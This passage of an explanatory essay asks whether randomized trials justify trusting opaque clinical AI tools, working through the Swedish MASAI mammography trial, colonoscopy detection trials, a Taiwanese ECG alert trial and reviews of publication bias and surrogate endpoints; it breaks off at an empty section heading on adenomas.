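# Randomized trials of clinical AI tools as grounds for trusting opaque models

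## What does it mean to trust an opaque medical AI tool on the strength of its trials?

Medical AI tools read X-rays, mark suspected growths on live video of the bowel and estimate risks from patients' records. Many of them contain an opaque model, meaning that people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, or explain this in usable terms, even if they can inspect its code. Health services have still adopted some of these tools, often on the strength of a randomized trial, which assigns participants by chance to the tool or to a comparison. Clinicians and philosophers disagree about whether good trial results are reason enough to trust such tools.

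In breast cancer screening, for example, European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), the registry entry for a large Swedish trial, describes a different arrangement. The commercial program Transpara gives each mammogram a cancer-risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist reads the exams that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10. The program also marks suspicious spots, and the radiologists see the marks and the score when they decide whether to call the woman back for more tests.

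Suppose an AI tool gives a woman's breast screening exam a score of 4. One radiologist reads the exam and finds nothing, and the woman waits for the next screening round. Under double reading, a second radiologist would also have read it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* points out that she will not notice any difference, because the examination itself goes ahead as usual. Nobody can say which features of her image made the score a 4 rather than a 10. Trusting the tool here means letting the score determine how many radiologists read the exam, without anyone checking the score itself. According to the university, many Swedish regions have already begun to work this way.

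### How an image model learns

Transpara uses convolutional neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following a programmer's rules for what cancer looks like. Developers collect mammograms with known diagnoses, for instance ones where a biopsy confirmed cancer, and label each image with its diagnosis. The network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers, called weights, which usually start out random. It takes an image as a grid of brightness values and outputs a number p between 0 and 1, the estimated chance of cancer.

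A formula then turns the gap between p and the label into a penalty. A common choice is −log p for an image with cancer and −log(1 − p) for an image without. A cancer that the network rates at 0.9 gets a penalty of about 0.1, and one that it rates at 0.1 gets about 2.3. The training program uses calculus to find which direction to change each weight to shrink the penalty, adjusts all the weights slightly, and repeats the cycle over a very large number of images. Finally, the developers test the network on labelled images they kept out of training.

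A feature is any pattern in the input that affects the output. In early layers, a small grid of weights slides across the image and produces a high number wherever the pixels match it, such as at an edge between dark and light. Later layers do the same with the results of earlier ones, so the patterns can become complex. Training, not a person, selects the patterns, keeping whatever lowers the penalty, whether or not radiologists have a word for it. These patterns can include shortcuts, which predict the label in the available data without being signs of the disease.

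Part of Transpara's design is public. *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system*, a study of version 1.6.0, describes one module that searches for calcifications (specks of calcium) and another that searches for soft-tissue lesions. The program combines their findings into suspicious regions, scores each region from 1 to 100, and derives the exam's score from those. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* explains that the version in the Swedish trial, 1.7.0, uses only the image, not the woman's age, risk factors or earlier mammograms. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), a German study of a version with the same algorithm, reports that a region score of 60 or more gives the exam a score of 10. So a radiologist can see where the program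 found something and whether it classified the finding as a calcification or a soft-tissue lesion, but not what in the image made a region score 64 rather than 58, even though that difference can decide whether the exam gets a second reader.

Some of this opacity is ordinary secrecy, since the maker does not disclose the details of its training data. Published accounts differ even on the quantity. Lehnen and colleagues report more than 200,000 mammograms for version 1.7, while the study of 7,533 mammograms reports over a million. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* distinguishes trade secrets from two other sources of opacity, the public's lack of technical training and the complexity of the algorithms. Regulation can force disclosure and education can improve technical skills, but neither reduces the complexity of the algorithms.

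If the maker published every weight, anyone with a computer could repeat the calculation on the woman's mammogram and get the same 4. They would still learn little about why the model gave that result, because what each weight contributes depends on the image and on a great many other weights. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (2026) calls this "inference opacity", a term borrowed from the researcher Anders Søgaard, meaning that experts who inspect a model cannot say why, in general, an input leads to its output. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* goes further and treats information about the function from inputs to outputs as unavailable. That is too strong for a network whose weights are published, because anyone can run the function, but they would still lack a usable description of it.

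### Three things people may not know

"Nobody knows how it works" can refer to the model's internal computation, the features it responds to, or why those features are associated with disease. We can understand one of these without understanding the others.

Radiologists regard thin lines radiating from the edge of a breast mass as a warning sign. If researchers add such lines to test images and then remove them, and the model's score rises and falls accordingly, they have identified one feature to which the model responds. They still know almost nothing about the calculations that turn an image into a score. Studying the software will not explain why the lines are associated with cancer, because that is a question about breast tissue. Lehnen and colleagues connect the lines with a reaction in which dense fibrous tissue forms around a tumour.

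For Transpara, even the list of features is uncertain. In *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*, Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues (2026) X-rayed an artificial breast containing an artificial tumour that radiologists judged highly suspicious. They took five images at identical, clinically typical settings and ran them through Transpara 2.1.0. The region scores ranged from 33 to 56, a wide spread given that no one had deliberately changed anything between images. The researchers could not tell whether the software was imprecise or something in their set-up caused the spread. They tested only one machine and one plastic breast, so the result is weak evidence about patients.

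Mirai, a model that estimates a woman's risk of developing breast cancer over the coming years, illustrates the third gap. *Are better AI algorithms for breast cancer detection also better at predicting risk* describes it as largely a black box and says it is unclear why it appears to perform well. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (2026) suggests that its signal may lie in diffuse properties of the tissue that precede any visible tumour. If so, a map of the influential pixels would leave most of the biology unexplained. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* (2026) notes that methods that rank inputs by their influence on a prediction do not by themselves establish a biological mechanism or a cause.

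### What randomization achieves

A randomized trial bypasses all three gaps. Suppose a study without randomization found fewer interval cancers (those diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one) at hospitals that bought the software than at hospitals that didn't. The buyers might also have had newer scanners, more experienced radiologists or younger patients. Statisticians can adjust directly only for differences that someone recorded.

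In a randomized trial of mammography screening, chance alone decides which group a woman joins, so nothing about her can influence the assignment, and large groups come out very much alike. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the Swedish trial, gives a median age of 53.8 years in one group and 53.7 in the other, among 105,934 women. Randomization also tends to balance characteristics that no one measured. Some imbalance always remains by chance, and a confidence interval, a range of effects compatible with the data, shows how much it could matter. When the groups' outcomes differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, the assignment is the likely cause.

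That reasoning requires no knowledge of the model's features or weights. It also can't identify which part of the assigned intervention caused the result. Women in the AI arm of the Swedish trial received a human-AI workflow that included the program, the cut-off at 10, and the radiologists who saw the program's marks and made the decisions. The trial compared that workflow as a whole with double reading.

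### Measuring right and wrong answers

The usual measures of accuracy all come from one table, shown here for 1,000 hypothetical women, 10 of whom have breast cancer. A score of 10 counts as a positive result.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 10 | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Score 1 to 9 | 1 | 909 | 910 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer who get a positive result, here 9 of 10, or 90%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer who get a negative result, here 909 of 990, or about 92%. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that come from women with cancer, here 9 of 90, or 10%. The other 90% are false positives, even though the program finds most cancers, because women without cancer outnumber women with it by 99 to 1.

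These proportions are close to real ones. Among 15,356 women in the German study, Transpara gave 1,223 a score of 10, and 102 of them had cancer, out of 115 cancers found in all. Its sensitivity was therefore 88.7% and its positive predictive value 8.3%. The true sensitivity is probably lower, since the study did not follow the women long enough to count cancers that both the software and the radiologists had missed. Radiologists then met to review the flagged exams and recalled 424 of the 1,223 women, including all 102 with cancer, which raised the positive predictive value from 8.3% for the software alone to 24.1% for the software and review combined.

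Positive predictive value also depends on how common cancer is among the women tested. If 100 of 1,000 women have cancer, the same imaginary program, with its sensitivity and specificity unchanged, flags 90 women with cancer and about 74 without, so more than half of its alarms are now correct. Moving the cut-off, by contrast, changes the sensitivity and specificity. Seven of the invasive cancers in the German study scored 9, so a lower cut-off would have caught them, but it would also have caused many more false alarms.

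Trials of labour-saving tools often test only whether the new arrangement is worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers fix in advance, not whether it is better. These are called non-inferiority trials. The Swedish trial set its margin at 20%, so it would succeed if the rate of interval cancers with the program was no more than 20% higher than under double reading. If the rate under double reading is 2.0 per 1,000 women, the margin allows up to 2.4 with the program.

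The trial shows non-inferiority only if the whole confidence interval lies below a 20% increase in the rate of interval cancers. Suppose the rate with the program is 5% higher, with an interval from 7% lower to 18% higher. The trial succeeds because even the upper end of the interval is within the margin. If the rate is instead 5% lower, but the interval runs from 30% lower to 29% higher, the trial fails to show non-inferiority despite its better central estimate, because it has not ruled out an increase larger than 20%. Statistics alone can't determine the margin. The registry entry ties the criterion for success to the balance between interval cancers and radiologists' workload, which requires a judgement about how much risk to accept in return for reducing that workload.

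### Evidence and justification

A randomized trial provides difference-making evidence, which is evidence that outcomes differ depending on whether the intervention is used. For Transpara, that means comparing the cancers found and missed with and without it.

Mechanistic evidence concerns the parts, activities and steps by which an intervention produces its outcome. Here it would include experiments on which image patterns raise the score and studies of how radiologists behave when they see a score of 10.

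Another dispute is about what entitles anyone to act on a tool's output. Reliabilism, as applied here, is the view that an output is justified if the process that produced and checked it is reliable, even if no one can explain it. Thomas Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) treats reliabilism as one of three strategies for dealing with opacity in medical machine learning.

Explanationism is the view that relying on a tool's output also requires some understanding of why the tool produced it. A writer quoted in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) expresses the worry behind this view by asking how patients can trust their lives to decisions "whose pathways are unknown and impenetrable".

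A person's position in one of the two disputes does not fully determine their position in the other. A reliabilist can still want mechanistic evidence as a sign that a process that has been reliable so far will remain reliable.

"Can we trust it?" is too vague a question to settle with any of this evidence. The Swedish trial tested whether a program's score could be used to decide if one or two radiologists should read a mammogram, not whether the program could replace radiologists entirely. The participants were women aged 40 to 74 in Swedish screening, and the trial used version 1.7.0 of the program, which had reached version 2.1.0 by the time of the experiment with the artificial breast. The question should therefore be whether the results of randomized trials alone justify relying on an opaque model for a specific task, patient group, hospital and length of time, and if not, what else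 would.

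## What have randomized trials of clinical AI tools found?

Most published trials have favoured the AI tool, but few measured whether patients lived longer or avoided serious illness. The Swedish mammography trial, MASAI, came closer than most because the researchers followed the women long enough to count cancers that screening had missed.

### How MASAI worked

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in southwest Sweden, and 172 opted out of the trial. After a radiographer took a woman's images, a random-number generator in the image archive assigned her to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. Neither she nor the radiographer knew which group she was in, but the radiologists who read the images did.

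Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how radiologists read exams in a mammography screening trial. Sixteen radiologists at a single unit in Malmö read the exams for both groups. Before each session they rolled a die, and read for the AI group if it showed a 4, 5 or 6. In that group, they saw the AI program's score for each exam from the start. The program's marks on the images were available only for exams that scored 8 to 10, and the radiologists were told to read the images without them first. The program also flagged the 1% of exams with the highest risk. The radiologists were supposed to recall those women unless the alarm was obviously false, but they recalled fewer than four in ten.

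The researchers wanted the score to influence the radiologists. Radiologists should raise fewer false alarms when they know that cancer is very rare in a batch of exams, and miss fewer cancers when they know that it is common.

The software failed on 342 exams in the AI group, and those exams went through standard reading instead. The researchers still counted those women in the AI group. Moving them out of that group would have weakened the randomization, because exams that the software can't process may differ from the rest. The software will also fail on some exams in clinics that buy it, so a fair test should include the failures.

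### More cancers found with fewer readings

The first of the three analyses, in 2023, was a safety check. Most exams in the AI group had only one reader, so many cancers might have been missed. The researchers had therefore decided in advance that they could halt the trial if detection fell to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with a usual rate of about 5. Among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 under double reading. Detection had not dropped, but the increase could have been chance, because the confidence interval for the ratio ran from 1.0 to 1.5.

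Lång and colleagues also broke down the AI group's results by score. Exams that scored 10 made up 7.2% of the total and contained 208 of the 244 cancers found. Among the 30,464 women who scored 1 to 7, radiologists found six cancers, or about one for every 5,000 exams. That rate counts only detected cancers, and only one radiologist, who had already seen the low score, read each of these exams. It is therefore less reassuring for the woman with a score of 4 than it looks. The researchers had to wait for the interval cancers to learn how many cancers had been missed.

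*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial's second analysis, which covers all participants except 19 who were excluded.

| | AI-supported (53,043 women) | Double reading (52,872 women) | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
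| Invasive cancers | 270 | 217 | 1.24 (1.04–1.48) |
| In situ cancers | 68 | 45 | 1.51 (1.03–2.19) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |

In situ cancers have not grown beyond the duct or lobule where they started. The increase in detection was now too large to put down to chance, and it came with only seven more false positives. Most of the additional cancers were small. Radiologists found 58 more invasive tumours of 20 mm or less in the AI group, but similar numbers of larger ones (44 and 48). Finding more small cancers may mean catching dangerous ones earlier, but some of it may be overdiagnosis, the detection of disease that would never have caused symptoms or death.

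The increase in detection also grew, from 20% in the interim analysis to 29% in the final one. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have become better at working with the program. Among the last 26,000 or so women, subtracting the interim counts from the final ones gives detection rates of about 7.2 per 1,000 with the program and 4.6 without it. So the rate rose in the AI group, but it also fell in the double-reading group, which practice with the program doesn't explain. Chance probably accounts for some of the change.

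Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the other, a reduction of 44.2%. This is much less surprising than the extra cancers detected, because sending about 93% of exams to one reader instead of two saves nearly half the readings, regardless of how good the scores are. The researchers didn't measure the time saved, but Lång and colleagues estimated at the interim stage that, at 50 exams an hour, the difference came to 4.6 months of work for one radiologist.

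### Why MASAI did not prove a 12% reduction in interval cancers

Gommers and colleagues published the trial's primary outcome, the rate of interval cancers, in 2026. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group (about 82 cancers) and 1.76 per 1,000 under double reading (about 93 cancers). The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

The whole interval lies below 1.20, the trial's 20% margin, so AI-supported reading was non-inferior. The trial did not show that it was better, because the interval extends above 1. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two arrangements were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this big about four times in ten. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports an absolute difference of 0.21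 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

Much of the coverage treated the MASAI trial's central estimate, a 12% reduction in the interval cancer rate, as an established effect. That figure is the trial's best single estimate, but the range around it is wide. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, headlined its announcement *MASAI RCT: 12% reduction in interval cancer rate using Transpara* (2026). The trade outlet Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that AI-supported screening had "achieved a 12 percent reduction", and a later commentary there referred to "significant decreases". Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) quoted a radiologist who called the reduction clinically relevant. ScreenPoint was more careful in *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography*,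 which called the figure "a descriptive 12% reduction".

MASAI was too small to establish whether the fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 was real. Lång and colleagues chose a sample of 100,000 to test the 20% margin, with superiority only as a secondary hypothesis. By the usual formula, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of that size.

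Even non-inferiority was fairly close, and the trial showed it only because the AI group happened to have a somewhat lower rate of interval cancer. If the rates had been identical, a confidence interval of the same relative width would have reached about 1.35, and the trial would have failed to show non-inferiority.

ScreenPoint also claimed 27% fewer aggressive interval cancers in its announcement, based on 43 cancers in one group and 59 in the other, in subtypes that tend to have a worse prognosis. Gommers and colleagues present the comparison as descriptive only, and a rough calculation gives a confidence interval for the ratio of about 0.5 to 1.1, which again includes no difference.

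One result in the 2026 report, sensitivity, did favour the AI group by more than chance would easily explain. It was 80.5% with the program and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031), while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The researchers counted interval cancers as missed by screening, so the sensitivity figures correspond to about 338 of 420 cancers and 262 of 355. Most of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, with a much smaller part from the roughly 11 fewer interval cancers. Each extra cancer found raises sensitivity, whether or not finding it helped the woman.

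According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, MASAI was the only randomized trial of AI-supported mammography screening with published results when its final report came out. No other trial had yet tested its findings with another program or in another country.

### The early colonoscopy trials

Researchers have run many randomized trials of AI in colonoscopy, where a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and removes suspicious growths. Computer-aided detection (CADe) marks suspected polyps on the live video. The usual outcome measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can become cancer.

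Trials of AI in colonoscopy need two separate groups of patients. As Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, the doctor usually removes an adenoma on finding it, so nobody can look for it again. With a mammogram, researchers can have the same image read with and without the software and compare the answers.

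Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results of two influential early trials of computer-aided detection (CADe) in colonoscopy. Wang and colleagues (2019) randomized 1,058 patients to colonoscopy with or without CADe and found adenomas in 29.1% of patients with it and 20.3% without. Repici and colleagues (2020) ran a multicentre trial of 685 patients and found adenomas in 54.8% with CADe and 40.4% without. CADe therefore helped detect adenomas in one more patient for about every 11 colonoscopies in the first trial and every 7 in the second.

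Without the software, doctors in the second trial found adenomas in far more patients than doctors in the first, yet the relative gain from using it was roughly 40% in both trials. This makes it harder to dismiss the first result as software making up for doctors who found few adenomas to begin with.

The additional adenomas were mostly small. In Repici's trial, the share of patients with an adenoma of 5 mm or less rose from 26.5% to 33.7%, and the share with one of 6 to 9 mm rose from 5.8% to 10.6%. Neither research team measured how many patients later developed or died of bowel cancer.

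### A trial that counted deaths

A Taiwanese trial, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), measured deaths among 15,965 hospital patients in the care of 39 physicians. The software used each patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate their risk of dying, and it sent the physician a warning if the risk was high.

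Physicians received a warning that the ECG indicated a high risk of death, with a request to "intensively attend to the patient's conditions". The part of the warning quoted in The Educated Patient's *ECG Alerts Powered by AI Could Reduce Deadly Cardiac Events* doesn't name a disease or suggest a treatment. Physicians could follow a link to the ECG and the software's prediction. Patients in the comparison group had routine care without alerts.

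Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review. The benefit was mainly among patients whose ECGs the software had classified as high-risk. Their hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' rates of death over time, was 0.69, with a confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.90. Physicians received warnings only about these high-risk patients, so a benefit should appear among them if the alerts work. The researchers had planned this analysis in advance, so they did not choose the subgroup after seeing the results.

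Death within 90 days is a good endpoint for a trial like this one because the physicians knew which patients had alerts. That knowledge could have affected their judgement of whether a patient's condition had improved, but it could hardly have affected the assessment of whether a patient was alive.

Another of the trial's results is harder to believe. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, a review of cardiology trials, reports that 0.2% of high-risk patients in the alert group died of cardiac causes, against 2.4% in the comparison group. A warning message would have to prevent more than nine in ten cardiac deaths to have that effect. Percentages this low in a subgroup must represent few deaths, so the true effect could be much smaller. The review also notes that several of the researchers declared a financial interest in the ECG system.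 The reduction in deaths from all causes is smaller and more credible, but a trial by an independent team would be valuable.

Nobody has established how the alerts saved lives. PH-KSP's *A large scale RCT study in Taiwan reveals that an artificial intelligence*, a summary of the trial, reports that flagged patients received more intensive care than similar patients in the comparison group. That could explain the difference in deaths, but it doesn't show which part of the care helped or what the software had detected in the ECGs. *AI-Enabled Electrocardiogram Alert Intervention Reduces All-Cause Mortality* (Iapoce, 2024) also describes the exact mechanism as unresolved. A hospital that adopts the system because of this trial would be relying only on the difference in deaths.

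Trials this size don't always measure deaths as their main outcome. The cardiology review describes another trial, with 43,234 patients, in which software checked ECGs for signs of a type of heart attack that needs urgent treatment. In the emergency department, the median time from arrival to the procedure that reopens the blocked artery was 82 minutes with the software's alerts and 96 without. Faster treatment is very likely to help, but time to treatment is not a direct measure of survival.

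### Trials that found no benefit

One well-known trial with a null result tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023, as a diagnostic aid. The researchers randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with their usual resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. The physicians completed 244 cases. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.60). Sánchez reports that GPT-4 scored 92% when it worked on the cases alone, so the physicians who had access to it got little benefit from a tool that outscored them.

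The trial was small and used written cases instead of patients, and newer models might produce a different result. But it shows why testing a model's accuracy alone can't replace a trial of people using it.

Han and colleagues list other disappointing results. In a trial at eye clinics, a program that diagnosed childhood cataracts on its own did significantly worse than doctors. Another program identified patients with an irregular heartbeat who were at high risk of stroke, but doctors given this information did not prescribe more clot-preventing drugs. In several colonoscopy trials, including a multicentre trial in community practice, CADe did not raise the primary measure of detection.

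### Why are so many results positive?

Han and colleagues found 86 trials, published between January 2018 and November 2023, in which a machine-learning tool affected patients' care. Sixty-five showed a significant improvement in the primary endpoint and another five showed non-inferiority, so 70 trials, or 81%, had a favourable result. Fifteen found no significant effect, and the cataract trial found worse performance.

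That count is now out of date. It ends before the ECG alert trial and the last two MASAI reports, and it doesn't cover newer kinds of software. More recent reviews are narrower. The cardiology review covers only one specialty, and the internal medicine review found only one randomized trial, the Taiwanese one, that reported a reduction in deaths as its primary outcome. Sánchez chose studies for their relevance and didn't try to collect them all, so his review can't be used to calculate a new success rate.

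The 81% figure may partly reflect how well the tools work. Developers usually test a tool on stored data before anyone pays for a trial, which should weed out many of the bad ones. Image software is also well suited to marking polyps on video. But there are reasons to think the published trials make the tools look better than they are.

Publication bias is the most obvious reason the published success rate could be too high. Researchers and journals may delay publishing a disappointing trial, or never publish it. Suppose 120 trials finish and half of them favour the tool. If all 60 favourable trials are published but only 15 of the others are, 60 of the 75 published trials, or 80%, are favourable. A success rate of 50% across all finished trials would then appear in the literature as almost exactly the rate that Han and colleagues found.

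Nobody knows how many completed trials have gone unpublished. Han and colleagues cite a review of 627 registered trials of AI technology, of which only nine were readily identifiable as published. Many of the others may have been unfinished, and some may have been published without an obvious link to the registry. Publication bias could therefore be large, but we can't estimate its size from this figure.

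A published trial can look successful even if the tool failed on the primary endpoint. Of the 16 trials where this happened, eight reported a significant improvement in a secondary endpoint. If researchers test a useless tool on ten independent outcomes, there is about a 40% chance of a significant result on at least one, which is why they should name the primary endpoint before they start.

The trials were also mostly small, with a median of 359 patients, and 54 of the 86 took place at a single centre. If doctors find adenomas in 40% of patients without CADe, a trial of that size has to observe a rise of about 10 percentage points for the result to count as significant. If the true gain is only 5 points, the trial will reach significance only when chance exaggerates the gain. Small trials combined with publication bias therefore inflate the apparent benefit as well as the number of successes.

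In a single-centre trial, the doctors may be unusually keen on the software or may have helped to develop it, and the patients may resemble those whose data trained the model. Han and colleagues didn't compare the success rates of single-centre and multicentre trials, so it isn't clear how much using a single centre affects the results. Large trials can have similar limits. In MASAI, all the radiologists worked at one unit and used one brand of mammography machine.

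A few groups also ran many of the trials. Gastroenterology accounted for 37 of the 86 trials, and four groups ran 24 of those: Wuhan University and the companies Wision AI, Medtronic and Fujifilm. Repeated success by the same few groups is weaker evidence than the same number of successes by unconnected teams.

The choice of endpoint is a less straightforward explanation. Slightly more than half of the trials measured diagnostic performance, such as how many adenomas doctors found. In the counts from Han and colleagues, these trials succeeded less often than the others, but they should have succeeded most often if researchers were getting good results by choosing easy diagnostic endpoints.

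| Type of primary endpoint | Trials | Favourable results |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic yield or performance | 46 | 35 (76%) |
| Patient behaviour and symptoms | 15 | 12 (80%) |
| Clinical decision making | 7 | 6 (86%) |
| Care management | 18 | 17 (94%) |

The numbers in the smaller categories are too low to support a firm ranking. The "care management" category includes how long patients' glucose stayed within a target range when software helped set their insulin doses, so improvement in this category doesn't necessarily mean that patients became healthier. Glucose matters to patients with diabetes, but it is also what the software is built to control. In all four categories, researchers could choose outcomes that the tool affected directly and that they could measure quickly.

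Effects on working time were much more mixed. Of the 52 trials that measured how long procedures or tasks took, 18 found a significant decrease, 13 a significant increase and 21 no clear change. All five radiology trials that measured time reported a decrease, whereas 12 gastroenterology trials reported longer procedures and only two reported shorter ones.

Cost and size help explain why so few trials measure deaths. If the ECG alert trial had enrolled 359 patients instead of 15,965, researchers would have expected, at the same death rates, six or seven deaths in the alert group and about eight in the other. They could not have told a life-saving tool from a useless one.

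## Do higher detection rates mean that patients are better off?

Trials that count deaths have to be very large, so most researchers instead measure a surrogate endpoint, an outcome such as a detection rate that stands in for what matters to patients. People go for screening hoping to live longer or avoid serious illness, so a higher detection rate counts in a tool's favour only if it leads to one of those.

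A surrogate endpoint is valid for an intervention if the intervention's effect on the surrogate reliably predicts its effect on the outcome patients care about. A correlation between the two is not enough. Suppose that doctors who find more adenomas have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer. Those doctors may find more because they examine the bowel slowly and thoroughly, and raising the detection rate in another way might not protect patients as much. A surrogate can therefore be valid for one intervention but not for another. The best evidence that detection rates are a valid surrogate for AI-assisted screening would be a series of trials of similar tools in which larger gains in detection went with larger falls in cancer or death, but no such series exists.

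### From a detection to a longer life

Suppose AI-supported reading finds a breast cancer that two radiologists would have missed. The woman benefits only if the cancer would otherwise have harmed her, and if treating it now works better than treating it when it would have been found anyway. The gain also has to outweigh the harm of treatment.

A higher detection rate can include overdiagnosed cancers, which grow so slowly that the woman would die of something else before she noticed any symptoms. Finding such a cancer can't help her, but she will probably still have an operation. Neither she nor her doctors will ever know that she didn't need it, because nobody can observe what the cancer would have done if they had left it alone. Researchers can estimate how common overdiagnosis is only by comparing groups of women.

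Finding even a dangerous cancer earlier may make no difference, because it may be just as curable two years later or may already have spread. Lead time, the period by which screening brings a diagnosis forward, can make useless screening look effective. For example, a woman's cancer might cause symptoms at 64 and kill her at 70. If screening finds it at 62 and she still dies at 70, her survival after diagnosis rises from six years to eight, but she lives no longer. A randomized trial can avoid this mistake by counting deaths among everyone in each group from the day they were assigned to it.

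MASAI's primary outcome was interval cancers, most of which are found when a woman notices symptoms. That makes them a better surrogate than cancers found at screening. They are still a surrogate, because some women with interval cancers would have done equally well, and others equally badly, if they had been diagnosed earlier.

### What were MASAI's extra cancers?

Adding the two kinds of cancer together gives a total for each group in MASAI.

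| | AI-supported reading | Double reading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 338 | 262 | 76 more |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 | 11 fewer |
| Total | about 420 | about 355 | 65 more |

Randomization should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers at the start. If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screening, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers. It had 11 fewer, so about 65 more women were diagnosed with cancer in the AI group than in the other.

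Chance could account for part of this surplus, since a rough calculation gives a confidence interval of about 10 to 120 extra diagnoses. The rest of the surplus must be cancers that double reading would have found at a later screening, cancers that would have caused symptoms only after the trial's follow-up, or overdiagnosed cancers. The surplus alone is not evidence of overdiagnosis, because a more sensitive test should find cancers one round earlier.

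Measured sensitivity can't separate these possibilities. Suppose all 76 extra cancers were harmless and the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93. Sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%, more than two-thirds of the reported improvement, but no woman would have benefited.

The types of cancer are more informative. The table below combines Hernström and colleagues' counts of cancers found at screening with Gommers and colleagues' counts of interval cancers. Each cell gives the AI group first. Non-luminal A cancers are the invasive subtypes that tend to have a worse prognosis. The interval figures for in situ cancers come from subtraction.

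| | Found at screening | Interval cancers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In situ | 68 and 45 | about 7 and 4 | 75 and 49 |
| All invasive | 270 and 217 | 75 and 89 | 345 and 306 |
| Invasive, non-luminal A | 98 and 77 | 43 and 59 | 141 and 136 |
| Invasive, over 20 mm | 44 and 48 | 38 and 48 | 82 and 96 |

The non-luminal A cancers fit the hopeful explanation well. Radiologists found 21 more of them at screening in the AI group, and 16 fewer appeared between screenings, so the two groups' totals are nearly equal. We would expect this if the AI program led to earlier diagnosis of cancers that would soon have caused symptoms. The AI group also had 14 fewer large tumours in total, although the confidence interval for the ratio between the groups, roughly 0.6 to 1.1, is consistent with no difference.

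About 26 of the 65 extra diagnoses were in situ cancers, and most of the others were luminal A, the invasive subtype with the better prognosis. In situ cancers seldom cause symptoms, so finding more of them would hardly lower the number of interval cancers, even if many would have become invasive years later. Radiologists found about 50% more in situ cancers in the AI group, yet AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* gives similar sensitivity for these cancers with the program (90.7%) and without it (91.8%). Sensitivity is a nearly useless measure for in situ cancers because they are rarely found without screening.

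Grade, which describes how abnormal the cells look, also gives mixed evidence of benefit. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the least aggressive, 10 were grade II, and 6 were grade III. The AI group also had 12 more high-grade and 9 more middle-grade in situ cancers of the milk ducts, while each group had 3 low-grade ones. Hernström and colleagues consider the high-grade in situ cancers worth finding because they are likely to become invasive, but accept that the middle-grade ones could add to overdiagnosis.

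An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, is more confident. It says the additional cancers suggest "a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis" because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But an overdiagnosed invasive cancer would also be small and confined to the breast. The near-equal totals for the more aggressive subtypes are better evidence of benefit, but those subtypes make up only a minority of the extra cancers.

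Later screening rounds could help distinguish early detection from overdiagnosis, provided that radiologists read both groups' exams the same way from then on. If the program found the 65 cancers one round early, about 65 more cancers should turn up in the double-reading group at the next screening, and the totals should converge. If the gap persists round after round, overdiagnosis becomes the more likely explanation. Convergence would not prove that women benefited, though, because a harmless cancer that double reading misses this year may still be there to find two years later. Fewer large or spreading cancers in the AI group at later rounds would be much stronger evidence of benefit. Hernström and colleagues think such a fall is possible but say only long-term follow-up can confirm it. The trial covered a single round (AJMC, 2026).

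### More adenomas, but mostly small ones

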